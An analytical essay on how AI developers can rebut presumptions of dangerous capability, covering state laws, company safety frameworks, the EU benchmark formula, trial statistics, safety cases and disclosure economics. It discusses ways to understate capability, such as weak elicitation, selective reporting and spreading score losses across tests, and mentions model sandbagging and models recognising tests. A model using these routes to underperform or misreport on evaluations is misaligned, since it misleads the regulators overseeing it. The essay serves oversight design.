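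Supporters of the bill had used the exemption to reassure people who publish model weights. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said they could release any covered model openly if safety tests reasonably showed that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defended the exemption as a way to aim the duties at models that could cause massive harm, and argued that removing it made the bill more costly without improving safety. The point about cost is fair, but the claim about safety depends on developers certifying only harmless models, when each developer would have judged its own model and saved money by clearing it.

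The committee's amendments removed the exemption in June 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after the exemption was gone, so his veto doesn't show whether he opposed it.

### State laws without an exit

Three states have since passed laws on the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them and finds their triggers practically identical. Each covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

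A developer above these thresholds can't avoid its duties by showing that its model is harmless. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, but Illinois's main duties begin a year later. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The lack of an exit is easier to defend here than it would have been in SB 1047, because the duties mostly concern disclosure. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold therefore has to do some paperwork and perhaps pay an auditor. These laws fit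 quite well with Heim and Koessler's idea of basing light duties on compute and burdensome ones on finer measurements.

But the finer measurements are then left to the developer. The Illinois law has no exit of its own, but it requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the developer can write an exit into that framework. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards before release. If the company promises stronger safeguards above some level of capability, it still saves money when its model scores below that level.

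No federal law imposes a similar designation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if its emergency management agency found the two substantially equivalent. Such a finding would change which rules a developer follows without requiring any evidence about the model.

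### Who gets the benefit of the doubt in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which they name dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards for models that have them. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

A framework can require safeguards once tests show that a model has a capability, or it can require them unless tests rule the capability out. Suppose a developer's model fails all 20 attempts to break into a computer system, which are too few to exclude a success rate of one in ten. Under the first rule, the developer has no further duty. Under the second, the developer has to apply the safeguards or run more attempts.

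The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 required the company to show that a new model was far enough below each capability threshold. If the company couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, as it had done for every earlier model. It therefore activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which made the model's weights harder to steal and restricted its help with such weapons.

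Doubt counted against the developer here, but Anthropic could still release the model because its safeguards were ready. A company in the same position without safeguards ready would have had to hold the model back, so it would have had a much stronger reason to decide that its tests ruled out the danger. I suspect whether safeguards are ready affects companies' behavior more than the exact wording of their frameworks does.

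OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, is closer to the other design. A model that reaches the "High" level in a category such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

OpenAI has also treated models as High capability when it was unsure they had reached that level. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

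These decisions look much like Anthropic's, but Anthropic had committed to treating doubt this way, while OpenAI appears to have had more choice. A developer that is cautious by choice can stop being cautious without breaking a promise when a competitor catches up.

### Declaring that a threshold has not been reached

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests. It sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model that crosses the alert threshold needs closer examination, but the company may still find that it has not reached the critical level.

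Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity by solving nearly all of an older set of difficult hacking challenges. It completed none of a newer, harder set from start to finish, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Moving to harder tests is sensible when a model does well on the old ones, but it means the company chooses the new test after seeing the old result. Readers have to trust that the company would have accepted a bad result on the new test.

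Anthropic had less evidence in February 2026, when it declared that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. The threshold was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that better tools could enable the model to replace such a researcher within three months.

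The respondents knew the job and had used the model, so their opinion is useful evidence, perhaps more useful than another benchmark. But 16 people is a small sample, and all of them worked for the company that a different answer would have burdened. Because the company judges its own evidence, the strictness of a rule-out requirement depends on what evidence the company is willing to accept.

Anthropic replaced this version of its policy later the same month. It explained that some models had come close to a threshold without clearly crossing it, and that quick tests could no longer show that their risk was low but did not show that it was high either. Version 3 relies more on periodic risk reports, which consider a model's capabilities and safeguards together. It also drops the earlier promise to hold back whenever safeguards fall short, regardless of what competitors do.

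A company can be more honest in a risk report of this kind than in a yes-or-no finding, because it no longer has to pretend that an ambiguous result is clear. But the consequences of doubt are less definite. Under the 2025 policy, failing to rule out a capability led to a named set of safeguards. In a general judgment about risk, the company can weigh the same failure against other considerations.

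### Lighter treatment for a model like the last one

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps providers meet their duties under the AI Act, also lets evidence reduce a provider's work. A provider can do less for a new systemic-risk model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, normally one that has completed the full risk assessment and whose risks the provider found acceptable. The new model stays in the systemic-risk class.

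The provider compares the new model with the reference model separately for each risk. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. The provider must also know of no change in the model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the provider can, for example, skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

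This is a sensible way to handle a small update, since a complete new assessment would mostly repeat the old one. It also gives developers a new reason to want a low score, because the new model only has to do no better than its predecessor. A developer could make an improved model look the same by working hard to elicit the reference model's capabilities and putting little effort into eliciting the new one's. The Code guards against this by applying its elicitation standards to the lightweight benchmarks too. But compliance is harder to check in these cases, because the provider is allowed to skip the outside evaluator who might have noticed a lapse.

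## What evidence can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but to prove that it can't, a developer has to generalize from the attempts it made to all the attempts it didn't make. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators readily produce evidence of what models can do but rarely offer statistically rigorous evidence of what they can't. The two applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

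The evidence needed depends on the claim. To rebut the EU presumption, a provider only has to show that its model is less capable than the leading models, which general benchmarks can do. Under a rule like California's abandoned exemption, a developer would have to show that its model can't help with particular kinds of attack, and a mediocre average score on general benchmarks doesn't establish that.

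### General benchmarks

The AI Act doesn't specify how to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) offers a method. The paper was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but it doesn't bind the Commission.

They start with 33 models' scores on four public tests: MMLU-Pro (academic questions with ten answer options), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They rescale the scores so that no test dominates because its results are more spread out. Then they apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the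 others, so this combination serves as a measure of general capability. It accounts for 69% of the variation between these models.

To get a model's total, the regulator multiplies each score, as a fraction, by that test's weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight, at 3.27, followed by MMLU-Pro at 2.60, MATH at 2.30 and HumanEval at 1.98.

The regulator picks a reference model on the border of the class and uses its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

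A model that scores 75% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval has a total of 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.61 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.89, far above the threshold. If each score were nine percentage points lower, the total would be 0.98 and the model would fall below the threshold. That result is borderline, since GPT-4o's own scores also give 0.98 with these rounded weights, but if each score were ten points lower, the total would be 0.88.

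A developer that wanted the same result from one test alone would have to lower the model's GPQA-diamond score from 55% to about 27%. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and it would look odd next to 90% on programming. Spreading the loss over all four tests is much less conspicuous.

To save developers money, Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a tiered version. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro skips the rest of the procedure. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that get past these need the full calculation, which would also include more expensive tests of models acting as agents. The model in the example could skip all of this by losing 11 points on MMLU-Pro, which would bring it down to 64%, even though its other scores would still give it a total of 1.60.

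In the trial data, every model that beat GPT-4o's total scored at least 68% on MMLU-Pro. Treating a lower score as evidence that a model lacks the capability therefore seems harmless as long as developers are honest, but a dishonest developer would know to make its model fail that test.

The proposal's robustness checks don't settle this problem. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors, typically five points, to the scores, the models' ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order). But random errors partly cancel out across four tests. A developer that wants to escape the class would make all its errors in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel out.

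Hobbhahn and colleagues' own table accidentally includes a misleading score. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33, although DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed it, came fifth. R1 kept using up its allowance of tokens (units of text) before it submitted an answer. They flag the result as broken, but a regulator who received only the total, from a developer with no reason to flag anything, would have allowed the release of one of the strongest models in the table.

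The proposal's main protection is a fixed test procedure that specifies how to prompt the model and how many runs to average. If the regulator gets a much better result with the same methods, the regulator's result counts. This works because models are compared with each other, so nobody has to find the most that a model can do, provided that all the models are tested the same way. The protection is weaker for agent tests because developers have more room to hold back effort, a weakness acknowledged in the proposal's list of possible ways to game the system.

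The numbers are out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues called GPT-4o an arbitrary choice, and by July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices. They also suspected that the best models had saturated HumanEval. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a regulator would need harder tests, new weights and a new threshold. The proposal recommends an update every six months.

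Improved tests of general ability could still miss particular dangers. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model can fall short of the frontier on general tests and still help with a cyberattack or nuclear attack. He proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for particular harms. To limit costs, he would reserve the most demanding safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. A model with mediocre general ability and one dangerous capability could therefore avoid the tests most likely to reveal that capability.

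### Forecasts from smaller models

A provider that notifies the Commission in January of a model it will finish in June has no scores yet to put into a formula. It can estimate them from scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of models of increasing size.

A company usually forecasts a planned model's benchmark score in two steps. First, it trains several small models, plots the loss of each against its training compute, and extends the curve to the planned model's compute. Then it uses a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a score. Meta forecast some of Llama 3's results in roughly this way, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025).

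Loss follows compute quite regularly, but predicting task performance from loss often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from earlier studies and found no predictable relationship more often than not. On some tasks scores rose and then fell, on others they had no trend, and on others they stayed flat before suddenly jumping. The jumps are the worst case for a regulator, because if several small models all fail, that looks like good evidence that the large one will fail too.

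Other researchers are more hopeful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* predicts benchmark scores directly from compute, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that such predictions can be reliable under controlled conditions. The two views are compatible, because a company that has trained many models in the same way may be able to forecast the next one's scores well, while an outsider with mixed public data can't. The regulator then depends on the company's private records to check the forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most methods need a family of models of different sizes or a broad set of existing scores, which a newcomer may not have.

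Post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, adds more uncertainty because it can raise scores substantially and makes models with similar compute differ widely. *Prescriptive Scaling* therefore estimates the scores that the best models reach at a given amount of compute, not the typical score. This is more useful for a rebuttal because a forecast of the typical score will be too low about half the time. In the example above, an error of about nine points on each test was enough to change the classification.

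Forecasters in other fields earn trust by being right repeatedly. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart found no such track record for AI capabilities, and they warn that models may become dangerous before there have been enough generations of them to build one. A forecast may be the best evidence available when it is made, but it is a poor reason to leave a model unclassified months later.

### What a run of failures proves

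Testers can give the model dangerous tasks, or harmless stand-ins for them, and count its successes. If it never succeeds, they can use elementary probability to calculate an upper limit on its success rate.

Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, the tester can reject the value of *p* that produced it at the usual 95% confidence level. The highest value that survives solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

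*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/*n*. Doctors call this approximation the "rule of three" and use it for complications that haven't yet occurred in any patient, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) explains.

| Failures without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
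|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

A developer with 300 failed trials and no successes can put the success rate at about 1% or less. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To get that chance below 5%, the developer would need about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker can make.

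Testing several capabilities requires still more trials for each one. A developer that tests ten capabilities, each at the 5% level, has ten chances to clear a dangerous model by luck. The simplest correction is to demand a 0.5% level for each capability, which takes about 530 failures instead of 300 to establish the same 1% limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test, which checks the results as they come in and stops once they are decisive. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

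Clean test results provide little evidence about whether a model can succeed very rarely. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) imagines a tester who runs 100,000 trials and sees no harmful result. If the model produces harm either 14 times or seven times in a million attempts, this result only doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. According to Kaur, though, a few hundred clean trials are strong evidence where harm is fairly common, sometimes stronger than a single observed failure of the model's safeguards.

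The formula also applies only if the model tried. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three times on each of 39 hacking challenges. It failed all 117 runs, so the formula would put its success rate below about 2.5%, but it had refused every task before using any tools. On defensive security investigations in the same study, it answered about 96% of the questions correctly. Kassianik and colleagues reported the refusals, and a developer seeking to rebut the presumption should have to report any refusals too.

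Those 117 runs weren't really independent either. Repeating a challenge mostly shows how consistent the model is on that challenge, and little about how it would do on the next one. An average success rate also doesn't show whether the successes are concentrated in a few tasks. A rate of 1% might mean that the model solves any task once in a hundred tries, or that it solves one task in a hundred every time. In the second case, an attacker who knows which task that is needs only one attempt.

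For these reasons, the limit applies only to the kind of task tested and the elicitation used. Kaur likewise argues that in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, the rate of harm depends on the procedure and the scoring as well as on the model.

A skilled tester can learn more from one attempt than an unskilled one from thousands. Suppose a thorough campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Now suppose a fixed list of prompts draws harmful behavior from a dangerous model once in a thousand tries, and from a safer one half as often. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results from this list to match the single failed campaign. If the testers would fail against dangerous and harmless models alike, their failure is no evidence either way,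 even if they repeat it many times. A developer can therefore report thousands of honest failures that prove almost nothing, and the regulator can discover this only by examining how the testers worked.

### Building an inability argument

However many times a model fails a puzzle, its developer still has to explain why those failures mean it couldn't help to shut down a power station. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to set out that explanation for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries already use safety cases.

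The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into smaller and smaller claims until test results can support them. It first separates familiar kinds of attack from novel ones. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for these the developer promises to monitor what happens after release and revise the argument if necessary.

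For familiar attacks, the developer describes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical skill but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios because, Goemans and colleagues reason, an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

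The template next uses proxy tasks, in the form of two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. Each set has a threshold based on how well people do without the model. The developer has to show that a non-expert working with the model doesn't reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Ideally, the developer sets the thresholds by testing real people, though study volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

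The last part concerns elicitation. If the threat is a sophisticated attacker, the testers should give the model tools and scaffolding, fine-tune it, and keep improving all of these until further work yields little and no failure looks accidental. Independent reviewers should then see the documentation and the transcripts of individual runs. The developer also has to argue that the model wasn't sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and very unlikely in current models, but that assurance is less convincing now that frontier models can often recognise a test.

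Goemans and colleagues list the objections that could defeat such an argument. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of easy scenarios may be incomplete. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly. Separate scores may miss what the model can do when it combines several skills. Attackers may know elicitation techniques they have no reason to publish, and a hostile state may be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws. After release, harm may spread faster than the developer can react, and the developer will be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

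Fine-tuning can also miss an ability if the examples don't suit the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did on one set of research tasks. Training a model to imitate people may therefore teach it a worse strategy than it would have found for itself.

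Conservative thresholds help with several of these objections, because a model far below the threshold can improve a lot without crossing it. They don't help much when a developer picks its own tasks, since it can choose tasks that make any margin look large. To address this, Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks or that developers follow a common standard.

The assumption that a model that fails in easy scenarios will also fail in harder ones is less secure than it looks. People normally learn simple things first, and models also tend to do worse on harder problems, but models' abilities are uneven. Barnett and Thiergart warned that a model may find a route to the harmful result that doesn't require the skill in the proxy task.

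An argument that depends on many reasonable claims can still be weak. If it depends on eight claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 66% chance of holding. The template treats each claim as simply true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims, which would at least make this weakness visible.

The template is useful because a critic can point to the exact step she rejects. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to write it, considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. But the institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* also warns that confidence should fall as scores approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tasks or the thresholds then matter more. This suits a rebuttal procedure fairly well, since a developer with a plainly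 weak model can make a convincing case, and a regulator has a principled reason to demand something else when the result is close.

### Testing the worst case

A developer can strengthen an inability argument by testing its model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, so its refusals offer little protection. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

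The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss in two ways. One removed its refusals, and the other tried to make it as capable as possible in biology or hacking, using relevant training material and access to tools. They kept the resulting models private and compared them with three rival open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework.

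The retraining clearly mattered in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' baseline. But the retrained version remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The retrained version and o3 were about level on further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

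The retraining made little difference in hacking. The original model hadn't been refusing these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level puzzles, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought this was feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, where failures go unnoticed, but would deter someone attacking a live system.

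OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues also judged that the release would add little to the risk from existing open models. If anything, their comparison overstated the added risk, because they retrained gpt-oss but not the other models.

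This is much better evidence than a low score from the released model, which in biology would partly have measured the model's tendency to refuse. It still doesn't prove that the tests found the most the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolding simple, and that an attacker might gain from putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn against relying too much on comparisons with existing models. If each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of them can still reach a dangerous level.

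METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR regarded six as urgent and considered five of those implemented. The sixth was to explain what result would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them, even to METR.

That omission weakens the study as a model for rebuttals. The result depended heavily on the test of laboratory procedures, the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a somewhat better score would have stopped the release. METR's review was also limited. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published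 review.

### How evidence goes stale

A demonstrated success remains valid evidence that a model can do something, but a failure can lose its value as evidence after the model's release. This can happen even if the released model stays the same, because its users get better tools, better fine-tuning methods or more computing power. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the hacking challenges with a budget of $0.80 per task and 86% with $2.10. If computing prices fall by about 62%, $0.80 per task will be enough to reach 86%.

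Some evidence becomes outdated sooner than the rest. Measurements should replace forecasts as soon as the model exists. Failures on particular tasks can become obsolete in a day if someone publishes a tool that supplies the missing skill. Worst-case tests should stay valid longer because the testers have already tried much of what an attacker would do, but they could use only the techniques available at the time.

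New methods may raise an older model's benchmark scores, but they usually raise the leading models' scores too, so the older model's ranking may not change. Benchmark comparisons therefore suit the EU's test, which measures a model against the leading ones, but not a regulator worried about a danger that doesn't depend on how other models perform.

Redwood Research's essay suggests treating a finding of inability as valid only under the conditions the developer tested. A red team of 100 full-time specialists is a reasonable proxy for the few lone terrorists who might misuse a model today, but not for everything the whole research community will discover over the next few years. The developer should therefore repeat the tests as methods improve. Goemans and colleagues include a similar duty in their template, with procedures for revising the argument and for taking the model offline quickly.

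The wording of a regulator's decision affects whether anyone has to repeat the tests. The European Commission's guidelines require a released provider to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If the decision relies on the model's 0% score in March, a better hacking tool in September arguably doesn't change those facts, since the model still scored 0% in March. If it relies on the claim that people couldn't get the model to succeed with the tools available, the new tool does change them.

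Repeated testing helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies after a bad result. A regulator who accepts an inability argument for such a model is therefore relying on the safety margin being large enough to cover future improvements to the model.

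## Does the right to rebut reward low scores?

A developer can raise its chance of release without changing its model, simply by testing it less thoroughly. Let *pH* be the chance of release after full elicitation and *pL* the chance after weak elicitation. Understating the model's capability pays if

(*pL* − *pH*) × *S* > *d* × *F* + *R*

Here *S* is what the developer saves if it is released from its duties, *d* is the chance that someone discovers the weak testing, *F* is the penalty, and *R* is the business the developer loses because of the lower score.

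Suppose, using invented figures, that weak elicitation raises the chance of release from 30% to 70%, the duties cost €20 million, the penalty is €15 million, the lost business is worth €2 million and the chance of discovery is 10%. The developer gains 0.4 × €20 million = €8 million on average and expects to lose 0.1 × €15 million + €2 million = €3.5 million, so it comes out €4.5 million ahead. Understating is no longer profitable if the chance of discovery reaches 40% or if the duties cost less than €8.75 million. The threshold for duties supports Heim and Koessler's case for keeping them light.

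The penalty in this example is the most the EU AI Act allows for a provider with a turnover of up to €500 million. If a released developer also lost everything it had saved when it was discovered, a 21% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. But skipping full elicitation also saves time and money. If that saves another €1 million, the advantage of understating in the original example rises to €5.5 million.

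### Why bad results may stay hidden

According to a classic result in economics, hiding bad data shouldn't work. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed "games of persuasion", in which a salesman or regulated firm tries to influence a buyer or regulator and can withhold data but not misreport it. If the regulator can tell that something is missing, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so the firm does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

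Imagine four equally common kinds of model, which break into a test system in 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of attempts. If every developer stays silent, the regulator assumes the average, 15%. Developers of the 0% and 10% models then gain by publishing their results. The regulator now assumes an average of 25% for those who stay silent, so developers of the 20% models publish too. Only developers of the 30% models are still silent, so the regulator can infer their models' rate.

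This unravelling requires that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows the firm has the information. The Duke University lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) explain that if the firm may have no information, it gets a "benefit of doubt" when it stays silent, which some informed firms exploit. The idea goes back to *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), in which Dye asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings.

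Suppose only half of the developers in the example have run the break-in test, and nobody else knows which half. Developers with results of 0% and 10% still publish. Those with 20% and 30% stay silent, as do the developers who never ran the test, and the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 18%. The developer of the 30% model benefits because the regulator can't tell it apart from a developer who never ran the test.

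A presumption of risk partly solves the problem of withheld test results, because a developer that submits nothing keeps its duties. But the presumption applies to the file as a whole, not to each test. If a file contains five test reports, the regulator may not know whether the developer ran a sixth test, on a fine-tuned version of the model, and left it out because of the result.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer allows for this because she knows how many items there were. Milgrom left open the case in which she can't verify that number, and a regulator reading a rebuttal often can't. The model that breaks in one time in ten has a 12% chance of failing every attempt in a batch of 20. If its developer runs ten batches, the chance of getting at least one such batch to report rises to 73%.

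In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue that an approver should correct for the number of hypotheses to the extent that testing more of them doesn't raise the cost of research. Rerunning a prepared AI test with different settings costs little, so the case for a correction is strong here, but the regulator can't make that correction without knowing the number of runs.

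A developer that can hide results also has a reason to gamble. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the example of a manager who can choose a project worth 4 for certain or one worth 0 or 6 with equal odds. The risky project is worth only 3 on average, but the manager may prefer it because he can publicise a 6 and hide a 0. By the same logic, a developer seeking release would prefer small, erratic tests to large, stable ones. It may also prefer to report less detail. In the model in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023), someone who designs a test that often yields no evidence, and who can pretend to have obtained none, chooses a pass/fail test.

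People are less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders withheld unfavourable information and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. An AI regulator may get little feedback, because it may decide only a few rebuttals a year and seldom learn which ones were wrong. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment in which choosing which evidence to show often distorted communication more than concealing evidence did, and some receivers partly overlooked the selection.

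Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, shows that letting regulators see every test can backfire. In her model, a company and a regulator both want unsafe products withdrawn, but the regulator is stricter. If the regulator sees every result, the company may stop testing early, because mildly bad results could force it to withdraw a product it still considers safe enough. When the two disagree strongly, even the regulator can be better off if the company tests in private and withdraws the product when it finds something serious.

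However, the objection depends on the regulator's starting position. In Herresthal's model, a company stops testing early only if the regulator already leans towards keeping the product on the market. Under a presumption of risk, the regulator leans the other way and the developer has nothing to lose by testing further, so disclosing test results at the rebuttal stage should do little harm. Once the regulator has accepted the rebuttal, the developer has something to lose, and a duty to report every later test could discourage it from looking for new capabilities.

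### Who controls the research

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask how much control a company should have when it pays for the research and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. In their model, the company gains the same amount from approval whether the drug is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Results arrive gradually and in public, and the company continues its research until the evidence is strong enough to submit or so discouraging that it gives up.

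If the company controls the process, it makes one take-it-or-leave-it request as soon as the evidence barely justifies approval. When research is free and delay is harmless, too many harmful drugs get approved this way, whereas a regulator that commits to a standard in advance avoids errors altogether. When costs are high, society can do better by leaving the company in control, because a regulator that doesn't pay for the research demands too much of it, and the company then abandons good drugs too early.

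General AI benchmarks are close to the case where research is free. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a benchmark is too expensive to require if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. There is little reason to let developers control tests that cheap. A study with human volunteers or a long red-teaming campaign is more like a clinical trial, and a regulator that kept asking for more of them could discourage developers of harmless models from seeking release.

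In Henry and Ottaviani's model, both sides gain when the regulator commits to a standard instead of deciding as it goes along. Without a commitment, the regulator keeps asking for more evidence, and the company, expecting this, gives up sooner. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 52 don't specify a sufficient score, so developers of mediocre models may not bother to collect good evidence. But a published pass mark also tells a dishonest developer what score to aim for. This problem doesn't arise in Henry and Ottaviani's model because the company can't hide or distort results.

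### An approval test for bluffers

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) derives a standard of statistical significance from the applicant's incentives, whereas the usual 5% standard doesn't depend on how much the applicant stands to gain. If a company with a bad product pays *C* for a trial and has probability *α* of winning approval worth *B*, it expects no profit when *α* × *B* ≤ *C*. The regulator should therefore set *α* at *C*/*B*. For an average Phase III drug trial, Tetenov puts this at around 15%, which is more lenient than the usual standard.

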